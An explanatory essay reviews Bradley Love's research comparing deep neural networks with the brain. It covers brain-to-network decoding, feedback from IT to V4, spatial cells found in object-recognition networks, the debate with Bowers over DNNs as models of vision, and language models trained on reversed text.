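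Much of this method's accuracy depends on the pretrained network. Ordinary classifiers, which learn to map voxels directly to labels, scored near chance on the same fMRI data because they had only eight or two images per category. W learns a general relation between voxels and units from all the images, and the network has already learned the categories. A W fitted without any horse images could therefore still let the network recognise a horse from brain activity. When Sexton and Love left out whole categories in BOLD5000, accuracy at the one layer they tested stayed the same or, for the lateral occipital complex, improved. They think the improvement came from having slightly more training data.

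### Feedback from IT to V4

Finding late-layer information in early regions would be odd if signals only travelled upwards from V1 to IT. Sexton and Love propose that this information comes back down. On their account, activity first travels from V4 to IT, carrying mostly simple image properties. IT then identifies the object and sends that information back over long-range connections. After that, the two areas influence each other.

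The blood-oxygen signal in scans is too slow to test this order of events, but the monkey recordings can be used because each image appeared for 100 milliseconds (ms), with a 100 ms gap before the next. Sexton and Love divided every trial into 10 ms steps and tested for Granger causality. One series of measurements "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. To test for influence from IT on V4, they compared two regressions that predicted V4's current value, one from V4's earlier values alone and the other from the earlier values of both areas.

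They did this with spike counts, and then with the KL divergence that each area produced when it drove a late layer. At first, V4 led IT in the spike counts, but IT led V4 in the KL series. Both analyses later showed influence in both directions. In a 2021 talk with the preprint's title, Sexton compared the late-layer match to a tracer, a marker that researchers follow through a system, and concluded that no region of the ventral stream can properly count as "early" beyond 70 ms.

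This is consistent with the feedback hypothesis but doesn't prove it. A third area could send category information to IT first and to V4 slightly later, and the analysis would still show IT leading V4. The IT signal also came from nearly twice as many sites, and a cleaner signal can seem to lead a noisier one. The spike counts are some evidence against this second explanation, because V4 led in those despite the same imbalance. Sexton's conclusion about all regions goes further than the data, since the monkeys had electrodes only in V4 and IT. Silencing IT while recording from V4 would test the feedback hypothesis more directly.

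VGG-16 has no feedback connections. Sexton and Love suggest that better models will need recurrent connections, which send activity back to earlier stages, and that these should link distant layers as well as neighbouring ones.

### Poor data and errors that grow

Early layers are much larger than late ones. The first layer of this VGG-16 has 262,144 units, whereas the first layer of the fifth block has 8,192. The Generic Object Decoding data had 659 to 1,004 V1 voxels per person. V1 might fail to drive early layers because the recordings were too noisy or had too few dimensions.

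Sexton and Love reply that a claim of correspondence needs data good enough to support it. Nobody should say that one noisy neuron corresponds to an entire layer, because it can't carry the layer's information. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims a match based on such recordings. But a thousand voxels are a coarse measurement of V1, which may itself carry much more information, so the recording's failure to replace an early layer doesn't show that V1 does a different job from that layer.

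Sexton and Love point out that each unit has its own regression, so a large layer makes no single regression harder. That is true, but 1,004 voxels can only vary in 1,004 independent ways, however many units they are used to predict. The better answer is a control in which they replaced the brain data with the pixels of the BOLD5000 images, compressed to 1,200 numbers per image. One person in that data set had 1,218 voxels in early visual cortex, and the other two had 495 each. The compressed pixels drove the earliest layers best, so the method isn't inherently biased toward late layers, and a limited number of dimensions is unlikely to explain the result alone. But pixels contain no measurement noise, so the control doesn't show whether noise matters.

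Another objection is that a translation error at an early layer might grow as it passes through more of the network. To check, Sexton and Love added random noise to one layer at a time and measured the disturbance at the last convolutional layer. The noise had a standard deviation four times that of each unit's normal activity. Noise added to the layer just before the last one caused the most disturbance, and noise added to earlier layers caused much less. The network had removed part of the noise instead of amplifying it.

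Sexton and Love call this result suggestive, which seems right. Random noise differs from unit to unit, so a filter that sums many units partly cancels it. A translation from fMRI is likely to make systematic errors, such as losing the same fine detail everywhere, which summing wouldn't cancel. A stronger control would blur the pixels and add noise until they were as unreliable as the V1 data, then check whether the best layer changed.

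Despite these objections, early brain regions very probably do carry a signal that late layers can use, because noise can't easily create information about objects. The objections cast more doubt on the finding that these regions don't correspond to early layers.

### Whether the brain uses the signal

Sexton and Love define task relevance by the network's task. None of the people or monkeys had to name an object. The people in one scanner study watched for repeated images, those in the other rated how much they liked each picture, and the monkeys just looked.

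The brain may therefore ignore a signal that the network can use. In the invented case, the second channel could be a copy of the category that arrives from elsewhere and has no effect on later processing, and the late layer would still reach 100%. To find out whether the brain uses the signal, an experimenter would have to disturb it in the living brain region and see whether the subject's recognition gets worse. Direct interface improves on correlation because it requires the matched activity to produce an answer, but it is the network that produces that answer.

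Grujičić and Illari similarly call the behaviour in the study "fairly thin". They compare the method to the common procedure in biology of removing a part from an organism and studying what it does in isolation. Sexton and Love extract an operation instead of a physical part, and the comparison is informative only if the translation from brain to network works. Grujičić and Illari still regard the method as about as direct a test as anyone can currently make of whether a brain operation and a network operation are the same.

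### Controlling V4 with a network

They compare it with an experiment that worked in the other direction, from network to brain. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo fitted a linear mapping from a DCNN to individual sites in macaque V4. They then used the network to design artificial images to push a chosen site above its highest response to natural images, or to activate one site while keeping the others quiet. The images drove the V4 sites as intended, and the network could also predict responses to these unfamiliar images.

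Bashivan and colleagues treat such control as one practical test of understanding. Grujičić and Illari are more cautious, because the experiment connects an image to activity in V4 but doesn't follow that activity through to recognition. Forcing neurons beyond their usual range may also reveal little about how they normally work. Sexton and Love study the other step, from brain activity to a label.

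The two studies reached different results about which part of the network corresponds to V4. Bashivan and colleagues used the network's V4-like stage to control V4, consistent with the hierarchical correspondence, whereas Sexton and Love found that V4 activity works best when fed into late layers. Grujičić and Illari conclude that both studies improve prediction and control, but that neither provides a mechanistic explanation, which would establish which parts of the brain carry out which operations. The evidence is compatible with more than one such assignment. They suggest building networks around an explicit hypothesis about which layer stands for which area, instead of looking for the best match after training.

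The invented case shows that both results could be true of the same region. In that case, the early layer explains 90% of the region's activity, so an experimenter who wants to control that activity should use the early layer, while one who wants to read out the category should use the late layer. The measurements therefore don't contradict each other, but the studies still disagree about V4's function because each relies on a different part of V4's activity to say what V4 does.

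### Hierarchy in later comparisons

Later research has weakened the case for inferring an ordered brain from a network's ordered layers. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (2023), St-Yves, Allen and colleagues trained networks to predict brain activity directly rather than to label objects. Their fMRI data came from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 scenes. One network had a single chain of layers and learned to predict activity in visual areas V1, V2, V3 and V4 together. The other had a separate branch for each area, trained only on that area's data.

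The branched design was about as accurate as the single chain in V1 to V3, and more accurate for 68% of voxels in V4. But only the single chain learned representations that took more steps for later areas. If predicting V4 required more processing steps than predicting V1, the separate branches should have learned that order or predicted badly. Both designs did learn one familiar kind of hierarchy, in which later areas respond to larger parts of the image.

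This result supports Sexton and Love's doubts about inferring the brain's organisation from a network's layers. It doesn't support their claim that V1 carries object categories, because St-Yves and colleagues measured only how well their networks predicted activity. Their best models accounted for between 37% and 78% of the explainable variance, depending on the person and area, and a hierarchy could still help explain the rest.

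The choice of network matters too, and Sexton and Love tested only one. Yang (2024) reports in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* that networks with the same architecture but different training line up with the brain in very different ways, even when they predict it about equally well. The middle layers of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, followed the visual hierarchy, but networks trained to classify objects, as VGG-16 was, departed from it in unexpected ways. However, Meta's *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) describes the activity of pretrained models as mapping reliably onto the cortical hierarchy.

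Another line of research tries to improve the translation itself. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose that researchers should translate between a model and a brain exactly as they would between two brains. They look for the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one subject's responses from another's as accurately as possible. A good set should also keep brain areas apart, so that V1 in one person resembles V1 in another more than it resembles V4. They score this separation as

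s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other subjects and b is the average dissimilarity to other areas. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.6.

In human fMRI data covering seven visual areas, Thobani and colleagues found that ridge regression, a linear mapping that penalises large weights, was best both at predicting activity and at telling the areas apart. Many researchers had expected a trade-off, with flexible mappings better at the first and strict ones better at the second. Matching units almost one to one was too strict and did worse at both. The linear scores also tracked the areas' distance from one another in the visual hierarchy. So early and late areas remain distinguishable across people, and if all areas become "late" in Sexton and Love's sense, they do so only in part of their activity.

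The same study gives a reason for caution about Sexton and Love's linear mapping, W. Thobani and colleagues trained copies of one network from different random starting points and tried to translate one copy's activity into another's. A linear mapping worked only moderately well at the middle layers, because each layer passes its signals through a curved function that distorts the linear relation. Predictions improved when the mapping undid this function before translating and reapplied it afterward. If a linear mapping works only moderately well between two copies of the same network, a brain region might also fail to drive a middle layer for reasons unrelated to what the region does.

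But Thobani and colleagues also found that predicting the network from the brain, as Sexton and Love do, is useful. Mapping from human brain data to the models clearly favoured networks whose units form a brain-like spatial map over networks without one, while mapping from the models to the brain barely distinguished the two. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, likewise predicted network units from recordings in macaque IT. They used 1,320 images, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). One monkey's IT predicted another's about as well as the reverse, but between monkeys and networks, prediction worked better in one direction than the other. Some network units had counterparts in IT and mattered for behaviour, while others were unique to the network.

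When researchers only predict the brain from the network, they can't detect the network's unique units, because the regression can give them weights near zero. In a direct interface, W has to set the activity of every unit in the layer, and the units it can't predict end up close to their average activity. The network can still reach the right label if its decision depends mainly on units that W can predict from brain activity.

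## When resemblance to the brain counts as explanation

Sexton and Love asked whether activity that matches between brain and network plays any functional role. Love's group later asked whether a match can arise for reasons unrelated to the function scientists assign to it. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) studied the "spatial cells" of the hippocampus and neighbouring areas, which many neuroscientists think form an animal's internal map. A place cell fires when the animal is in a certain part of a room, a head-direction cell when it faces a certain way, and a border cell when it is near a wall.

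Luo and colleagues suspected that cells like these would turn up in any sufficiently complex system that takes in images, even one with no use for a map. They tested this by using object-recognition networks as null models. A null model lacks the supposed mechanism, so it suggests what researchers would find without it.

### Place cells in a network that never navigates

The team built a virtual laboratory room where a simulated animal could stand at any of 289 locations in a 17-by-17 grid. At each location it turned full circle and took a view every 15 degrees, giving 24 views per location and 6,936 in all. The network received each view separately, with no information about the animal's movements or the order of the views. The main network was VGG-16, the design Sexton and Love had used. Luo and colleagues repeated the analysis with ResNet-50, another convolutional network, and with a vision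 transformer. They tested each design both after training on photographs and with random weights, before any training.

Luo and colleagues then used linear regressions to predict the animal's location, its heading and its distance to the nearest wall from the activity of a layer. They fitted these decoders on views from some of the locations and tested them on the others, keeping the networks' weights fixed. With 30% of the locations used for fitting, predictions from every network were more accurate than both random guessing and a fixed guess such as the centre of the room. This included the untrained networks, although the untrained VGG-16 was less accurate than the trained one.

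The paper plots the decoding errors in graphs but doesn't state their values in the text. It measures them as a fraction of the area's width, so a location error of 0.05 is a miss of 5% of the width. For comparison, always guessing the centre would miss by a straight-line distance of about 0.4 on average.

Low errors are less surprising than they look, because a procedure could achieve them by just matching each new view to the most similar familiar one. When 30% of the locations are in the training set, a location inside the grid has about a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) that at least one of its four nearest neighbours is among them. That neighbour is only about one-sixteenth of the width away, so matching could often come within 0.06. This could work even in an untrained network with random weights, because neighbouring locations give similar images and similar images tend to give similar activity.

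Luo and colleagues next checked each unit against criteria that neuroscientists had published for real cells. The border score, for example, compares a unit's average activity near a wall, b, with its average activity in the centre, c:

border score = (b − c) / (b + c)

A unit's score is the highest it reaches for any of the four walls. It counts as a border cell if that score is above 0.5, which requires more than three times as much activity near the wall as in the centre. Many units in VGG-16, in both early and late layers, met the criteria for place, head-direction or border cells. Most responded to a mixture of properties, often to both place and direction. The untrained networks also contained such units.

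In the exclusion test, the team ranked the units by how strongly they showed one of these properties, removed the highest-ranked ones, and fitted new decoders to the rest. Accuracy barely fell even after they removed a large share, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoders reduced accuracy more, though some decoding was still possible. Luo and colleagues concluded that spatial information is spread across the whole population, and that scientists should stop cataloguing cell types by intuition.

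The test shows that the information is also available elsewhere, but the removed units could still have a role. Suppose ten units carry the animal's east–west position, each with some noise. If an experimenter removes the three least noisy units and fits a new decoder to the other seven, it will do almost as well. But a brain area that received input only from those three would lose the signal completely, and it couldn't refit its connections immediately.

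### The reviewers' objections

eLife, which publishes reviews alongside papers, called the findings "important" but the direct evidence for the conclusion "incomplete". One of the three reviewers was largely sympathetic, and wondered whether the paper was fighting a battle that theorists had already won. The other two thought it claimed far too much.

The third reviewer argued that the network's units don't meet the standards neuroscientists apply to real cells. Head-direction cells in the brain respond almost the same way wherever the animal is, but the example units in the paper also responded to location, which suggests they were detecting some visual feature of the room. When an experimenter moves a prominent landmark, the brain's head-direction cells all rotate their preferred directions together, even those tuned to directions facing away from the landmark. Independent detectors of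 visual features wouldn't do that. The border units looked like detectors for one wall seen from one angle, but many real border cells respond whichever way the animal faces. Place units that responded regardless of direction would have been the most convincing evidence, but they were a small minority and weakly tuned.

A further difficulty, which the first reviewer pointed out, is that several of these cell types keep working in the dark, when a purely visual network would have no input. Head-direction cells also receive signals about the animal's own movement, which let it stay oriented without light, according to *Adapting hippocampus multi-scale place field distributions in cluttered environments optimizes spatial navigation*. The reviewer also suspected that the virtual room was unusually easy because its walls had distinctive markings, and doubted that rodents, the usual subjects of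 this research, see as well as these networks do.

The paper also left out experiments that intervene on place cells. In 2015, de Lavilléon and colleagues stimulated a reward pathway in sleeping mice each time a chosen place cell fired. After waking, the mice went to the spot the cell represented. Robinson and colleagues (2020) used light to activate place cells for a rewarded location, and mice then acted as though they had reached it. The third reviewer cited both as evidence that the case for place cells has never rested on their firing patterns alone. These experiments are strong evidence against calling the cells superfluous in a living animal, although they don't show that place cells matter more than cells with less tidy firing patterns. Luo and colleagues had cited opposing evidence, including studies in which damage to the hippocampal system did not consistently impair navigation.

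Finally, decoding a position is different from navigating. An experimenter can combine many weakly tuned units to estimate position well, but the network itself never has to navigate. The reviewer wrote that before calling certain units unimportant for spatial cognition, the team would need to remove them from a network that navigates and test whether it can still do so.

Grid cells were missing too. They fire at points that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor, and Dorrell and Whittington (2026) describe this as the most surprising single-neuron response yet found. A detector for the view of a particular wall could easily be mistaken for a place cell in one room, but it is harder to see how such a detector would produce a regular lattice.

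### A null model and what it can show

Luo and colleagues replied that the reviewers had mistaken the paper's purpose, which was to argue that anyone who announces a new cell type should first check whether it also appears in a system without the supposed function. They said they were not proposing the network as a model of the brain, so they did not need to reproduce every finding, including those on darkness and rotating landmarks. They also defended linear decoders as a standard tool for finding what information a population of neurons contains.

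They also promised new experiments, in which they would blur the images to match rodent vision, try different rooms, and alter a room to see whether the units' preferred places shift as those of real place cells do. eLife marks the paper "Not revised", and its text has not changed since August 2024.

The reply is sound as a defence of null models, but Luo and colleagues claimed more than that in the paper. They wrote in the abstract that intuitive notions of cell type "should be relegated to history". In a short version presented at a conference the same year, they described the brain itself as a non-spatial, general information-processing system in which such cells inevitably arise. A null model can't establish that the brain works this way.

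The result still shows that a unit can meet the published criteria for a place, head-direction or border cell in a network that nobody built or trained for navigation, so meeting them is weak evidence that a cell is there to support navigation. To go further, a researcher could apply the same criteria to the brain and to the null model and compare the proportions that pass. If 30% of hippocampal neurons and 30% of the network's units passed, the count would not be evidence of a special spatial system. If 60% of the neurons passed, with sharper tuning, the difference would need explaining. Luo and colleagues did not make this comparison, which was the third reviewer's main complaint.

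A random network can also be a theory instead of a null model. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* argues that dedicated connections that learn about place cannot easily explain many features of real place cells, and proposes random connections instead. If that is right, place cells could arise without special wiring and still be what the animal uses to find its way. Luo and colleagues call the cells "inevitable", which is a claim about how they arise, and "superfluous", which is a claim about what they do. They have much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

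### Bowers, Love and Mok on what a model must do

Love is wary of superficial resemblance, but he doesn't side with psychologists who reject DCNNs as models of human vision. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2023) make the case for rejection in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They accept that DCNNs predict brain activity and human errors better than other models do, but argue that these predictions reveal little about mechanism because the image collections used don't test any hypothesis about which features matter.

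In ordinary photographs, for example, things shaped like cats are also covered in fur. A network that relied on texture could predict activity in a brain that relied on shape, as long as shape and texture went together in the test images. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues separated them by giving a picture of a cat the skin of an elephant. People still see a cat, but a standard network classified it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues want models to be tested with experiments like this, which change one thing at a time. They argue that DCNNs account for almost none of the findings psychologists have collected this way.

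Bowers and Love largely agree on the first half of this argument. Sexton and Love had already objected that shared variance may have nothing to do with the task. Love and Mok disagreed with Bowers about the remedy. Their commentary, which Love lists as *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux* (2023), takes its title from a complaint that Allen Newell, a founder of AI, made in 1973. Newell thought psychologists were settling one either/or question after another, such as whether people search memory item by item or all at once, without ever combining the answers into a working whole.

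Love and Mok feared that Bowers and colleagues would repeat this mistake by replacing networks that can recognise objects with toy models, each judged against a checklist of laboratory findings. Such models might not fit together. This approach would also neglect what Love and Mok consider the most basic test, whether a model can perform its intended task. A model of object recognition that can't recognise objects leaves out the thing it is supposed to explain, however many illusions it reproduces. Love and Mok expected models to be imperfect while the science is incomplete. This agrees with Love's preference for model selection, where one failure counts against a model only if a rival does better. A 2019 commentary of his is titled *Model comparison, not model falsification*.

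In their reply to the commentaries, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues accepted that deep networks will be important in modelling vision, and noted that nearly everyone agreed on the need for psychology. They still disagreed with many commentators about the purpose of models, how to judge the match between networks and people, and the value of other kinds of model. They also blamed marketing hype for many unjustified claims.

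Love and Mok's test depends heavily on what counts as a model's "intended" task. Love's own model, SUSTAIN, can't recognise a beetle in a photograph, and a modeller has to tell it whether the legs are thick or thin. It still passes, because its intended task is to sort items whose features are already known. A small model of one visual illusion could pass for the same reason, so the test excludes fewer toy models than it first seems to. Passing is also only a minimum requirement. The Brain-Score results showed that better recognition need not bring a better match with the brain, so performance can rule out a bad model without identifying the best one. To identify the best one, researchers need experiments like the cat with elephant skin, which Love and Mok's position allows them to add to the data that models must predict.

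The test also applies to Love's work on spatial cells. The third eLife reviewer asked for a network that navigates, which is close to what Love and Mok had asked of Bowers a year earlier. The test doesn't apply to a null model, which only has to produce the evidence in question, but it does apply to a claim that spatial cells are unnecessary for spatial cognition.

*Adaptive stretching of representations across brain regions and deep learning model layers* (2025), a later study that Love co-wrote, comes closer to using a resemblance as an explanation. Monkeys judged either the colour or the direction of moving dots, and the relevant feature changed from trial to trial. In several brain areas, representations stretched, meaning that activity became better at separating whichever feature mattered at the time. A network trained on the same images and rewards learned the task and showed the same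 stretching, although it had no built-in mechanism for attention. The researchers could therefore suggest a cause for the resemblance, which is that reducing errors on this task is enough to produce stretching. This explanation can be tested, because if it is right, the effect should be absent before training.

### Prediction and explanation since 2025

Much larger models have made the dispute more urgent. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick (2025) consider foundation models, which are large networks trained on vast amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. These models now predict neural activity and behaviour very well. Serre and Pavlick think neuroscientists should use them, but argue that good predictions aren't an explanation until someone links the model's computations to brain mechanisms. In November 2026, neuroscientists were still divided over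 whether these models would help them understand how brains work, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

One reason for doubt is that the resemblance may be too easy to obtain. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) holds that networks trained on large and varied data tend to arrive at the same representations. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) takes convergence as the default for vision and asks where brains and networks diverge. If he is right, almost any good network should match visual cortex, so a match can't favour one account of the brain's mechanism over another. This extends Luo and colleagues' argument from random networks to well-trained ones. However, the hypothesis is disputed, and convergence could also mean that trained networks and the brain have found the same solution to the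 same problem.

Some researchers now look for tests that distinguish between similar models. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. They differed when researchers used each model to design images to control the firing of neurons in monkeys. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who helped to establish the match between DCNNs and IT in 2014, discusses a related strategy in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). He, Golan and Raju used it in 2020, when they created images that two networks labelled differently and asked people which label was right. Both approaches address part of Bowers's complaint, because the experimenter chooses images to separate hypotheses instead of taking whatever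 a photograph collection contains. They also suit Love's model selection, because they compare models on the same data.

Mariya Toneva, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, treats AI models as model organisms. Biologists study fruit flies partly because they can alter a fly's genes to see what happens, and researchers can alter a language model far more freely than a human brain. Oota, Gupta and Toneva did this in *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2023). They removed information about one property of language at a time, such as sentence structure, from a model's internal activity, then measured how well the rest predicted fMRI recordings of people listening to a story. Each removal made the predictions worse. Researchers can use this method to find out what the match between model and brain depends on, which they can't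 learn from a single score. But biologists expect findings in flies to carry over to other animals because the animals share ancestors and genes. A language model has no such relationship to the brain, so each finding must also be checked in people.

Love does not oppose measuring similarity. He co-wrote *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (2025) with Toneva, Kriegeskorte, Griffiths and many others, according to the ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers. The paper offers cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning a common framework for measuring how far two systems' representations agree, translating both into a shared space, and making one system more like the other. It treats whether similar representations lead to similar behaviour as an open question. A measure of alignment is thus a starting point for an explanation, which is consistent with Love's arguments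 about correlation.

### Whether an AI itself understands

All of this concerns what scientists understand about the brain. Love doesn't appear to have written about whether an AI system itself understands anything, and his publication list has no title on the subject. His closest work is on large language models, which he called "neither stochastic parrots nor faithful models of human language processing" in a November 2024 post. Emily Bender and colleagues coined "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning.

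The post introduced *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, for which Love and his co-authors trained language models on neuroscience papers, some with the text in normal order and some with it reversed. Both kinds did equally well at predicting the results of neuroscience experiments, and both beat human experts. No human language runs backwards, so success at this task is poor evidence that a model processes language as people do. Love and his co-authors attribute the models' success to a general ability to find predictive patterns in any structured input. The experiment doesn't test whether a system with this ability understands what it reads.
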